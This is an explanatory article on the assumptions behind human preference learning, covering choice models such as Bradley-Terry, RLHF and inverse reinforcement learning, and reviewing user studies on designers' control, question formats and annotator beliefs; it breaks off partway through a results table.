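# Assumptions in learning human preferences: feedback biases, designer influence and goal stability

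## What does preference learning assume about people?

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from their choices, ratings or behaviour. Engineers use it in recommender systems, design tools, robotics and the training of the language models behind chatbots. The methods exist because people find it hard to put a goal into numbers. *DT-PBO* (2025), a paper on finding a person's favourite option with few questions, gives the example of rating a slice of cake. Someone who rates the taste at 7 would struggle to explain why it is not an 8, but can easily say they prefer chocolate cake to carrot cake. A preference-learning system gathers many such easy answers and fits a hidden scale of value to them.

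Fitting a preference model requires a theory of how people answer. Critics of the usual theories say that the person using the system has little control over it, that the mathematics treats systematic errors as random, and that it assumes the person's goal is fixed.

### Two day trips

Suppose a traveller has a free Saturday and a planning app. The app asks whether they would prefer a coastal walk or a museum visit, and the traveller picks the walk. After some more questions like this, the app draws up an itinerary.

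The traveller is the designer here, meaning the person who uses the system to make or choose something and whose goal the system tries to learn. The company behind the app is the developer. It decides which questions can appear, how they look on the screen, and which formula turns answers into numbers. The two roles are easy to confuse because engineers often call themselves the designers of a learning system.

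The app tries to learn a utility function, which gives each trip a number for how well it serves the traveller's goal. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) reviews the conditions that preferences must meet for such a function to exist. They must be asymmetric, meaning that a traveller who prefers the coast to the museum does not also prefer the museum to the coast. They must also be negatively transitive, meaning that if the coast is no better than the museum, and the museum no better than the zoo, then the coast is no better than the zoo. A traveller who prefers the coast to the museum, the museum to the zoo and the zoo to the coast does not meet these conditions, and no three numbers can represent those preferences.

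Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some behavioural economists doubt that preferences exist at all. They suspect that the word is a convenient label for the predispositions, social norms and feelings of duty that produce choices. Most work on preference learning doesn't address this dispute and assumes that the function exists.

### From utilities to choices, and back

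Even a traveller with a perfectly good utility function may answer the same question differently on two evenings. The app therefore also needs a choice model, a formula for the probability of each answer given the utilities. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a positive strength p, and the chance of choosing an option is its share of the total:

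P(coast over museum) = p(coast) / (p(coast) + p(museum))

A scale of value should allow negative numbers too, so the usual next step is to write each strength as the exponential of a utility, p = e^u. Dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by e^u(coast) then leaves

P(coast over museum) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(coast) − u(museum)))

Only the difference between the utilities survives. Adding ten to both changes nothing, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Many versions include one more number, the rationality parameter β, which multiplies the difference:

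P(coast over museum) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(coast) − u(museum)))

If β is 1, the coast has utility 2 and the museum has utility 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 0.73, so the traveller picks the coast 73% of the time. A higher β means the traveller picks the better option more reliably. With the same utilities, a β of 3 raises the figure to 95%. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes behaviour as fully random at β = 0 and as becoming optimal as β grows towards infinity.

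Preference learning uses the formula in reverse, to estimate differences in utility from choices. Suppose the app asked the traveller the same question 100 times and the traveller chose the coast 73 times. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.70. With β set to 1, the estimated difference in utility is the natural logarithm of the odds, 0.99, which is very close to the true value of 1. But the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.55 to 1.44, and halving its width would take four times as many answers.

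Nobody asks the same question 100 times. The model is useful because it pools answers to different questions. Ten trips make 45 possible pairs but only nine independent differences in utility, so each answer bears on many pairs. If the coast beats the museum by 1 on the scale and the museum beats the zoo by 1, the model implies that the coast would beat the zoo 88% of the time, so the app doesn't need to ask. Pooling relies on an assumption that Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, calls the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a third trip to the menu must not change the odds between the first two, but real people's choices do depend on what else is on the menu, through what psychologists call context effects.

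The backward calculation also depended on knowing β. The data fix only the product of β and the utility difference. Seventy-three choices in 100 fit a β of 1 and a difference of 1, but they fit a β of 0.1 and a difference of 10 just as well. A careless traveller with a strong preference therefore looks the same as a careful traveller with a mild one. *DT-PBO* has the same ambiguity, because its fit depends only on the ratio between the variance of the noise and the prior variance of the utilities. Developers resolve the ambiguity by convention, which does no harm to the ranking of trips as long as β is the same for every answer. It does more harm when reliability varies. If the traveller answered questions about museums while half asleep, museums will seem closer to their rivals in value than they are.

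One common explanation for the randomness in people's choices is the random utility model, which Benavoli describes. It assumes that a person adds a new random error to each option's utility when choosing, then takes the option with the larger total. Errors from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, produce exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Gaussian errors produce the closely related probit model. In both of these basic versions, the errors follow the same distribution for both options, so they add noise without favoring either one.

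### The same idea in three kinds of system

Preferential Bayesian optimisation comes closest to the planning app. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of something when each test takes a lot of time or money. It models the unknown function and uses the model to pick the next test. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) adapted this to cases where nobody can measure the function directly and the only evidence comes from "duels" between two options. They modelled the probability that one option wins as a logistic function of the difference between the two options' hidden values, which is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

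The system starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions the person might have, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer. To choose the next question, it uses an acquisition function to score possible pairs of options by how useful an answer would be, then shows the person the highest-scoring pair. The prior is usually a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which similar options tend to have similar values, so an answer about one coastal walk also shifts the estimates for others.

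González and colleagues use an exploration rule that selects pairs of options for which the model's estimate of the preference probability is uncertain. They point out that two options of nearly equal value will split the answers close to half and half however often the system asks, so a rule that selects the pair with the least predictable outcome can keep repeating a question that adds little information.

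Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the choice model on a much larger scale. In the basic recipe Lambert describes, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between pairs of its responses and use them to fit a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. The most common reward model is a Bradley-Terry model, and its training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the choices people made. If the reward model scores two responses at 2 and 1 and the annotator chose the first, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more strongly to match that choice, whether the annotator made it carefully or by mistake.

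The designer is harder to identify in this arrangement. Paid annotators answer many of the comparisons, and the chatbot's eventual users may want something else. Developers write the annotators' instructions, build the interface and decide how much of each answer to keep. Lambert notes, for example, that some early work recorded strength of preference on an eight-point scale and then reduced it to a binary signal for training.

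Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, can do without questions altogether. It infers a reward function, the counterpart of a utility function for an agent that acts step by step, from what a person does. Control theorists studied essentially the same problem from the 1960s, and the version now in use goes back to Stuart Russell in 1998. It has since reached vehicles in real traffic and route-planning in Google Maps. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form of the choice model, known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability of taking action a in situation s is

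P(a in s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / (sum of e^(βQ(s, b)) over all available actions b)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. With two actions, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model with Q in place of u. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed actions and combining the result with a prior gives a distribution over possible reward functions. That distribution may stay wide no matter how much behaviour is observed, because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well.

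*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats both comparisons and demonstrations as choices that approximately maximise reward. In a comparison, the person sees both options on the screen, whereas in a demonstration the alternatives are implicit and consist of everything else the person could have done. The developer has to decide what those alternatives are.

### Where control, bias and stability enter

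How much control people have over preference learning depends partly on who chooses the questions. In preferential Bayesian optimisation, the acquisition function picks each pair and the traveller only says which of the two is better. In the basic loop, a traveller who remembers a friend's tip about a lighthouse can't suggest it, or explain that the day must end near a railway station. In RLHF, the developer arranges the comparisons. IRL lets people act as they like while the system observes, though its active variants choose the situation from which the next demonstration starts. People can also lose control later, when the system acts on what it has learned, and the formulas above don't specify how much of that the designer may overrule.

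The form of the choice model determines how it treats bias. A single β allows for only one kind of error, which becomes rarer as the gap in utility widens and favours neither option at a given gap. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) make this point about RLHF in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, since developers typically use one fixed β for all annotators and comparisons. If that β is read as a measure of overall noisiness, they write, it implies that departures from the true reward are uniform random noise.

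Suppose the traveller leans towards whichever trip comes first on the screen, and this lean adds 0.5 to that trip's utility. If the app always lists the coast first, the traveller will choose it 82% of the time instead of 73%, and the app will estimate a utility difference of 1.5 instead of 1. Collecting more answers will narrow the uncertainty around 1.5 without correcting the error. If the app shuffles the order, the lean helps each trip equally often, the traveller chooses the coast 72% of the time, and the estimate is 0.94, close to the true value. Some biases therefore behave like noise if the developer randomises what triggers them. Shuffling cannot help with a bias tied to the option itself, such as a weakness for the trip with the prettier photograph.

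IRL relies on a stronger assumption about people. The formula allows for mistakes in choosing an action, but Q values each action as if the person could foresee its consequences and would plan perfectly from then on. For example, a traveller might drive for an hour to a crowded beach because they have never heard of the quiet cove ten minutes away. A system that knows about the cove, and assumes the traveller does too, will tend to conclude that the traveller enjoys crowds or long drives.

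The system assumes that preferences are stable when it combines its data. The basic versions calculate the probability of the whole record by multiplying one factor for each answer or action, and every factor uses the same utility function, regardless of when the person answered or acted. Suppose the traveller chooses the coast over the museum 73 times in 100 during the summer, then hurts a knee and chooses it 27 times in 100 during the autumn. Over both seasons, the traveller chose the coast 100 times out of 200, so the app infers that the two trips are equally good, although the traveller had a clear preference in each season. Lambert raises the same problem for RLHF, whose tools come from a tradition that expects rewards to be stable, whereas human preferences drift with experience and may shift even while one person labels a long series of examples that the model treats as independent.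 RLHF also fits a single function to comparisons from many annotators.

### The critique by De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski

In *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* (2021), Sebastiaan De Peuter, Antti Oulasvirta and Samuel Kaski argue that AI should cooperate with designers rather than automate their work. They propose "AI-assisted design", in which an assistant has a generative user model of how the designer's goals, reasoning and capabilities produce the designer's behaviour. The assistant would use this model to infer the designer's goals and then give advice without getting in the way.

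The call to cooperate concerns control, since the designer keeps solving the problem while the AI assists. The user model is relevant to bias because a system that models the designer's reasoning and capabilities can attribute a poor choice to a human limitation, whereas a system with a single β can attribute it only to random noise or an odd goal.

De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski (2023) published an article under the same title in *AI Magazine*. Its abstract restates the case for cooperation and user models without singling out a rival method. In *Next gen AI designers won't crush human creativity*, an Aalto University news item about the work, Kaski describes the broader aim as helping people reach goals even when these are "initially unclear or evolving". An unclear goal is a harder case than a changing one, because a system that tracks a changing utility function still assumes the person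 has one at each moment.

The complaint about bias applies to all three kinds of system, because comparisons and demonstrations rest on the same kind of choice model. When presenting later work on choice models, some of the same researchers (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues) list human biases as a challenge for the standard model, Bradley-Terry. The mistake takes different forms, though. The assumption of perfect planning does less damage with comparisons than in IRL, because someone comparing two finished itineraries does not have to plan a route.

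Another worry is that every comparison takes up a person's time. Preferential Bayesian optimisation is designed to reduce the number of comparisons, and González and colleagues found that modelling the correlations between options drastically cut the number needed to find the optimum. Their demonstrations include standard mathematical test functions, but people get tired and change their minds, so the saving for a human designer could be smaller. RLHF data costs developers hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, but it covers a huge range of prompts, so that figure is little guide to how many questions a traveller must answer to plan a Saturday.

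The assumptions about noise and stability are part of the standard model, but the designer's lack of control comes largely from how developers build the loop around it. Preferential Bayesian optimisation does let an algorithm choose the questions, but the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for who picked the pair. A developer could let the traveller propose comparisons, add the lighthouse to the list or reject both trips and start again, and could still use the same mathematics to learn from the comparisons that followed.

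## How much control do designers keep?

The mathematics doesn't determine how much control a designer gets, so that depends on the systems people build. Researchers have compared several such systems, mostly in design optimisation, where software searches for good settings of a product's adjustable features.

Control can mean setting the goal, steering the search or making the final choice, and a designer may lose one of these while keeping the others. Most of the evidence covers only how much control people feel they have. In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) asked designers to rate agency (how much they felt they were conducting the design) and ownership (how much they felt they owned the final designs) on seven-point scales. A further measure, expressiveness, comes from the Creativity Support Index, a standard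 questionnaire about tools for creative work, and covers how far the tool lets people be creative and express themselves. None of these ratings measures how much the designer changed the outcome.

### A virtual hand with four settings

Chan and colleagues recruited 40 novice designers, most of them master's students, to tune a way of touching objects in virtual reality. The Go-Go technique lets a virtual hand reach things beyond arm's length. Near the body, the virtual hand moves exactly as the real one does. Once the real hand is further from the shoulder than a threshold D, the virtual hand's distance becomes

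r + k(r − D)²

where r is the real hand's distance from the shoulder and k controls how quickly the virtual arm stretches. The designers had to choose D and k, the strength of a vibration that signals contact with a target, and the point at which the vibration starts. Their brief was to make touching a target as fast and as accurate as possible.

Twenty designers led their own search. They had an hour to move four sliders freely, try targets as they went, and start a formal evaluation of 36 reaches whenever they wanted. The other twenty worked with a Bayesian optimiser, which picked 40 designs in turn, the first ten at random, and they carried out 36 reaches with each. They then chose three finalists from the Pareto-optimal designs, meaning those that no other tested design could beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. There were only 3.3 such designs on average, so they often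 had little choice even at this stage.

| Measure | Designer-led | Optimiser-led | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial error (overshoot) | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm | Yes |
| Completion time | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms | No |
| Agency | Higher | Lower | Yes |
| Ownership | Higher | Lower | Yes |
| Expressiveness | 44.9 | 23.0 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 14.9 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Effort | 24.9 | 13.7 | Yes |

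The optimiser-led designers ended up with more accurate designs and found the work less demanding, but they felt much less in charge of it. They were not significantly less satisfied with their designs or less confident in them. The expressiveness index weights each factor by how important people judge it to be for the task, so some of the gap in scores could come from optimiser-led designers deciding that self-expression mattered less here.

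Some of the gain in accuracy may also have come from practice rather than the optimiser. The designers tested their own designs, and before the final measurements each optimiser-led designer had made 1,440 formal reaches, while the average self-led designer had made about 450, plus an unknown number of informal ones. Chan and colleagues re-measured each person's three finalists in random order, which evens out practice among those three designs but not between the groups. The optimiser-led sessions were also more repetitive and longer, averaging 78 minutes against 52. Six participants linked their low sense of ownership to boredom or lack of enjoyment, so a shorter session might have produced better ratings.

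In the interviews, six designers said they wanted to express ideas to the optimiser, especially when they disagreed with its proposals. "I wish I can just tell the AI I don't like it," one remarked. Another wanted a smaller gap between vibration and contact but had no way to ask for it. A third resented having to evaluate designs that obviously wouldn't work. One felt that the outcome didn't reflect who they were and thought other people would get the same design. But four designers rated their sense of ownership highly, and some of them felt that the optimiser was adapting to their performance.

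### From measured performance to stated preferences

The optimiser in this experiment learned from measured speed and accuracy, not from designers' stated preferences, which limits how far the results apply to preference learning. The brief also set the goal for both groups, so the optimiser-led designers mainly gave up control of the search.

A preferential system would have helped some of them. The designer who wanted to reject a proposal could have chosen the alternative. It would have done little for the designer who wanted a smaller gap, because a choice between two complete designs doesn't show which slider mattered, though a richer question format might. Ownership would probably suffer less in a preferential system, since the result would depend on the designer's own taste, but agency might suffer just as much because the system would still decide what to show next. Testing this would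 require giving designers the same task and the same optimiser, and varying only whether the optimiser learns from measurements or from choices.

Novices may also mind less than people with firm ideas of their own. In *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023) studied expertise in a system that did learn from preferences. Sixty people each worked on one of three tasks: summarising news articles, improving the colours of photos or simplifying 3D models. In each round they ranked four versions and could set aside any they couldn't judge. From the fifth round on, the optimiser used their rankings to generate new versions, and they could stop as soon as they were satisfied. The task ended after 20 rounds if they hadn't already stopped.

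The more experienced participants were less satisfied with the results than the novices were. The satisfaction score combined four questions, including whether people thought they could do better by themselves. Experienced participants also went through more rounds before stopping, but this difference was statistically significant only in the photo task. The two groups' results were about equally good on most of the objective measures.

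Ou and colleagues suggest that experienced people judge by more criteria than the optimiser can satisfy, and so keep noticing flaws that further rounds won't fix. If so, designers lose some control before the first question, when the developer decides what the system can vary. The photo system could adjust brightness, contrast, saturation, temperature and tint, so someone who wanted to brighten only a face couldn't do it, however many versions they ranked.

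The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. "Experienced" only meant more experienced than the other participants, each experienced group had six or seven people, and half of the 20 people in the photo task had no work experience in photo editing. The objective measures for photos recorded how far the colours had moved from the original, which is a poor guide to whether the picture looked better. Everyone used the optimiser, so the experiment can't show whether experienced people would have been happier working alone.

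### Giving some of it back

Later systems offer several of the things that Chan and colleagues' participants asked for, most directly the ability to skip hopeless designs. Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Multi-Objective Bayesian Design Optimization*, let designers exclude a range of values for one slider or a whole region of the design space from the optimiser's search. Designers can also set the sliders themselves to propose a design. Mo and colleagues found that designers explored more widely with this system than without an optimiser. Their designs were comparable in quality to those from an optimiser running without designer input, the process was more efficient, and the designers were substantially more engaged.

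Marking forbidden ranges requires a designer to think in exact numbers, often about several sliders at once. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025) replaced this with requests in plain language, such as asking for larger fonts. An optimiser generates a batch of promising candidates. A language model uses the request and the results so far to pick the candidate that fits best, and gives a reason for the choice. Designers reported more agency than with a system-led method, and the system matched the performance of Mo and colleagues' approach with a lower cognitive load. However, the language model can only pick from the optimiser's batch, so a designer who wants something else has to move the sliders by hand.

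Designers often wanted explanations too, including ten of the optimiser-led designers in the virtual-reality experiment. *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2024) describes CoExBO, a system that provides explanations to experts who are choosing which experiment to run next. In each round it offers two candidates, one from ordinary Bayesian optimisation and one that also takes account of the expert's beliefs, which the system estimates from the expert's earlier choices. Charts show how much each ingredient or setting contributed to a candidate's score, and the expert picks the one to test.

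Adachi and colleagues deliberately made the expert's influence fade. For the belief-based candidate, the system averages the expert's estimated belief with the prediction of its own statistical model. It follows from their formulas that in round t the weight on the expert's belief can be at most

1 / (1 + γt²)

With γ at 0.01, the value Adachi and colleagues used in their experiments, this limit is 50% in round 10, 20% in round 20 and about 6% in round 40. By round 40 the two candidates should be very similar, so the expert's choice makes little difference. In return, they proved that the search eventually converges as fast as ordinary Bayesian optimisation, even if the expert's beliefs are badly mistaken.

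Four battery researchers used the system to look for the electrolyte mixture with the highest conductivity. Explanations made them better at picking the more conductive candidate, and the search went faster. One researcher relied heavily on the optimiser's suggestions at first, while another trusted their own preferences throughout, even as the statistical model improved. The trial shows that explanations can help, but four people are too few to show how often.

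A bigger obstacle to using the same scheme for ordinary preference learning is that the researchers' "preferences" were beliefs about conductivity, which a measurement could prove wrong. Phasing out a belief makes sense as data replaces it. But if the choices express the goal itself, as they do for a traveller planning a Saturday, phasing them out would mean optimising for something the person never asked for.

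### Who sets the limits?

Constraints can increase or reduce a designer's control, depending on who sets them. In Jetton, Campbell and Hoyle (2025), *Constraining the Feasible Design Space in Bayesian Optimization With User Feedback*, the constraints come from the designer, whose feedback teaches the system which designs are feasible while it searches for a good one. This is useful for requirements such as ergonomics or ease of manufacture, which designers may recognise easily but struggle to write as formulas.

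Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design*, took the opposite approach. Their system handles a business requirement so that designers can concentrate on how an online ad looks. If x is a design, f(x) its appeal to the designer, c(x) the share of viewers that a separate model predicts will click on it, and λ the minimum acceptable share, the task is to

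maximise f(x), subject to c(x) ≥ λ

The designer chooses between pairs of ads. To pick each pair, the system multiplies the expected value of the better ad by the estimated probability that both ads meet the minimum.

A preliminary study gave the researchers a reason to take this job away from designers. Twelve professionals each ranked three sets of three ads, once by taste and once by how many clicks they expected. Only 3 of the 36 predicted rankings matched the actual order, fewer than the 6 or so expected from guessing. The rankings by taste didn't match clicks well either. Everyone judged the same three sets, so an unusual set could have distorted the result, but the study gave no evidence that professional judgement was a good substitute for click data.

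In the main study, 11 professional designers made 50 choices in each of two tasks. The researchers told them to consider only their own preferences when the constraint was on, and to consider clicks as well when it was off. Nine of the 11 answered a question about stress favourably, and one complained that without the constraint the system kept showing terrible ads. Iwai and colleagues didn't ask about agency. With the constraint on, the designers were freer to follow their taste, but the system also steered the search away from ads they might have liked but that the model predicted would perform badly. Some designers wanted to limit the search themselves, because clients often settle the broad colours and layout before the work begins.

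Designers have a harder time keeping control when they can't see everything the system will produce. Some apps now generate their interfaces on demand, so a user may get a screen that no designer has reviewed. *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that learns a designer's standards from ordinary work on example screens. The designer describes a screen, picks one of eight generated versions and edits it. The tool then rewrites a text document of style rules to reflect the edits, adds the finished screen to its examples, and adjusts a model that scores how well new screens fit the designer's intent. The tool writes the rules, but the designer chooses among screens that follow different versions of them.

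Lee and colleagues tested the tool with 12 practitioners, who each created four screens for each of two apps. They then blindly compared screens from the generator they had trained with screens from its original version. They preferred the trained generator's screens in 61.5% of the comparisons that had a winner. Eight of the 12 favoured the trained generator overall, three were evenly split and one favoured the original. The original was a fairly strong baseline because it already had example screens and an automatically written style document.

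These comparisons come closer to measuring control than a rating of agency does, because they test whether the designer's input changed later screens in a direction the designer liked. Two participants who started with the same app also ended up with different generators. One produced lighter screens with action buttons in several columns, and the other tended to use a dark green header. This is some evidence against the worry that everyone who works with an optimiser will get the same design.

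But the designers' influence was still inconsistent. One participant repeatedly made edits that later screens did not reflect. Several wanted to attach comments to their edits or set lasting guidelines in advance, so that they wouldn't have to correct the same thing again. An edit shows what someone changed, but often not why, or whether the change should apply everywhere. By the last round, the scoring model ranked the version a designer had chosen above an unchosen one 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

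### When more control makes the search worse

Designers who lead their own search can leave many alternatives untried. In the virtual-reality experiment, six of the 20 self-led designers described a form of anchoring, in which they kept refining an early idea instead of exploring others. One was unhappy with the result but unwilling to spend the time to start again. The self-led designers tried 271 designs on average and the optimiser-led designers only 40, but when Chan and colleagues divided the design space into equal blocks, the optimiser-led designs fell in about 1.5 times as many blocks. Experience may not prevent the problem, as *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) mentions a hypothesis that experts, who often change only one or two variables at a time, hold back progress later in a search.

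Some ways of returning control could make this worse. Suppose a designer with four sliders rules out a third of each range after a few disappointing trials. Only (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, of the design space is left, and the optimiser can't test whether the ban was a mistake. Mo and colleagues observed wide exploration, which suggests that designers don't usually restrict the search this much, but the comparison was with designers working unaided, who may explore rather little. A safer design might let bans expire or have the optimiser occasionally request a test in a banned region. Chan and colleagues propose leaving the designer in the lead and running the optimiser in the background, where it could widen the search by suggesting an alternative whenever the designer lingers in a well-explored area.

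How much designers' control matters depends on the task. Chan and colleagues conclude that an optimiser can help novices when agency is not critical, and tuning a virtual hand is a plausible example. Its users will benefit from greater accuracy whoever finds the settings, and a test can show whether accuracy has improved. The case for overruling a designer is much weaker when the goal depends on the designer's own taste, because no measurement can show that the system was right.

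## How do developers' choices shape the answers people give?

When a goal is a matter of taste, a preference-learning system has little to learn from except people's answers, and developers influence those answers before any learning begins. The developer of the planning app decides whether the traveller rates one trip, chooses between two or ranks four. The developer also decides whether the traveller can answer "no preference" and what to write on the screen about each trip.

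If one system serves many people, the developer must also choose whom to ask. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on this problem, gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that learns to help academics review papers. If the developer collected more data from people who write long reviews, the system would learn mostly from senior academics with time to spare, although an overworked postdoc's shorter reviews may be just as expert.

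### Ratings, choices and rankings

A rating scores an option directly, but people use scales inconsistently. A trip that earns a 7 at the start may earn a 5 once the traveller has seen better ones. Choices avoid this problem because the traveller only compares the trips on the screen, but each answer carries less information. A choice between two trips has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit. A ranking of four trips has 24 possible outcomes and provides up to 4.6 bits, though it takes longer.

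Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six question formats. They wrote the paper in 2022 but didn't publish it until 2026, so the language model in the study is an old one. The formats were:

- a slider for rating one option
- a choice between two options, with ties allowed
- a separate slider for each of several options
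- a ranking of several options without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a hybrid, in which people placed several options on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent" and so showed both the order and the gaps.

Every format also had an "I don't know" option. The researchers recruited 635 people online and kept the 360 who passed their quality checks. Each person used one format for one task, either getting good summaries of three news articles or improving the colours of three photos. Each format had 30 people per task. People could stop early once they were satisfied, as in the earlier study of expertise by Ou, Mayer and Butz.

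The single slider did worst. People who used it went through more rounds than people who chose between two options or rated several at once. Showing several options made each round longer, but in the text task people spent about as long per option as they did when choosing between two.

Ou and colleagues recommend the hybrid, reporting that it produced higher utility than every other format in both tasks. Their statistics support this only for photos. In the text task, the hybrid did not score significantly higher than either kind of ranking, and it scored lower than the choice between two options. The scores are also hard to compare. For choices and rankings, "utility" was the optimiser's own estimate of how much people liked the results, and choices and rankings don't determine the scale of that estimate. The formats based only on ratings used a different optimiser. People's satisfaction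 didn't differ significantly between the hybrid and the choice between two options in either task, although hybrid users in the photo task felt they had given clearer feedback.

The format had a more striking effect on how people expressed uncertainty. In the text task, people who had to rank options without ties ticked "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could declare a tie, according to the researchers' fitted model. They may have done so to avoid inventing an order. The difference was in the same direction for photos but wasn't significant. People with the same opinion may therefore give different answers depending on whether they can declare a tie.

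Developers must then decide how to handle these answers. Ou and colleagues left ties and "I don't know" answers out of the data for the choice and ranking formats because their optimiser could not represent them. Leaving answers out can change the estimates substantially. Suppose the traveller picks the coast 60 times, picks the museum 20 times and declares a tie 20 times. If the developer drops the ties, the odds are 60 to 20, and with β set to 1 the estimated difference in utility is 1.10. If the developer counts each tie as half a win for each trip, the odds are 70 to 30 and the estimate falls to 0.85. In a note added in 2026, Ou calls measuring preferences "an interface design problem before it is a modeling problem", and this example shows why interface design and modelling are hard to separate.

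### Are choices less biased than ratings?

A common argument for asking people to choose between options rather than rate them is that people choose more accurately than they rate. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of the mathematical case for choices depends on this difference in accuracy.

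One model of biased feedback assumes that bias distorts ratings without changing the order of the options. In its main example, true values run from 0 to 1 and a person's average rating is the square of the true value. Two options worth 0.1 and 0.2 receive average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.03, so random noise can hide it more easily.

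The bias slows learning. The loss from sometimes picking the wrong option can shrink as slowly as 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of ratings, so halving it can take 16 times as much data. If people's choices follow an unbiased Bradley-Terry model, the loss shrinks at least as fast as roughly 1/√n, so halving it takes at most about four times as much data.

Ji and colleagues then gave the choices the same bias as the ratings, and the advantage disappeared. For a simple problem with two options, they proved that

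(ratings needed) / (choices needed) < 0.25σ²

where σ² describes the amount of random noise in the ratings. Ratings therefore need less data whenever σ² is 4 or below. That allows for typical errors of 2 on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1, so even extremely noisy ratings would come out ahead.

This result depends partly on how the model treats choices. It keeps utilities between 0 and 1 and in effect sets β to 1, so a person comparing the best possible option with the worst would pick the best only 73% of the time. Someone who chooses more reliably would need to answer fewer questions, and choices could regain their advantage even with the same bias. The theory also leaves out biases that change the order of options, such as the traveller's tendency to pick the trip with the prettier photograph.

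Ji and colleagues conclude that choices are probably less biased in practice, since methods based on them have worked so well. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the bias, and the methods may have succeeded for other reasons. The comparison of six formats can't show whether they are right either, because nobody had an independent record of what the participants wanted.

### What annotators believe about the system

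Answers can also depend on what people expect the system to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer route away from it. Someone who wants to arrive quickly and safely might prefer the cliff road if the driver is an expert and the longer route if the driver is clumsy, even though their goal is the same in both cases.

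Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real answers. They showed one group a video of a simulated self-driving car that obeyed traffic laws and avoided obstacles. A second group saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After quality checks, the analysis included 46 people in each group.

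People who had seen the crashes gave more cautious answers than people who had seen the good driving, but the effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious about two times in three, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so it isn't clear which video had the effect. The researchers analysed only the answers that people were extremely confident about, and the videos might affect less confident answers differently.

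In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, annotators' accurate beliefs about the system led to the best results in only some cases. The researchers varied how often an agent acted at random and how often an artificial annotator thought it did. When the agent acted at random half the time, accurate beliefs led to the best results. When it did so a tenth of the time, an annotator who wrongly assumed the agent was perfect got better results than one with accurate beliefs.

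Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators a representative sample of the system's current behaviour. They distinguish this from manipulation, in which a developer hides the system's failures in order to influence the answers. For example, a developer who showed annotators only a self-driving car's successful drives might collect preferences for bolder driving and train a more reckless car.

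### Teaching people to answer as the formula expects

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to fit a model of how people choose, instead of improving the model's fit to people as researchers usually do. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. Most moves lose a point, a coin earns a point, reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths.

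People can judge such paths in at least two sensible ways. One is partial return, the total points earned along the path, which most RLHF methods assume people use. Another is regret, the number of points the path's decisions lose compared with the best possible play. A path that collects a coin but leads away from the destination may look better than another path by partial return but worse by regret. The traveller faces the same ambiguity when comparing two plans for a morning, because one may be more fun while the other finishes closer to the afternoon's activities. If the app is built on the wrong rule, it will infer the wrong preferences from honest answers.

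The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other by displaying the relevant score beside each path, training people to calculate it, training them on one game before testing them on another, or changing only the question. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the intended rule.

| What changed | Intended rule | Control group | Influenced group | Significant difference? |
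|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Score displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training on another game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training on another game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Question wording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
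| Question wording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |

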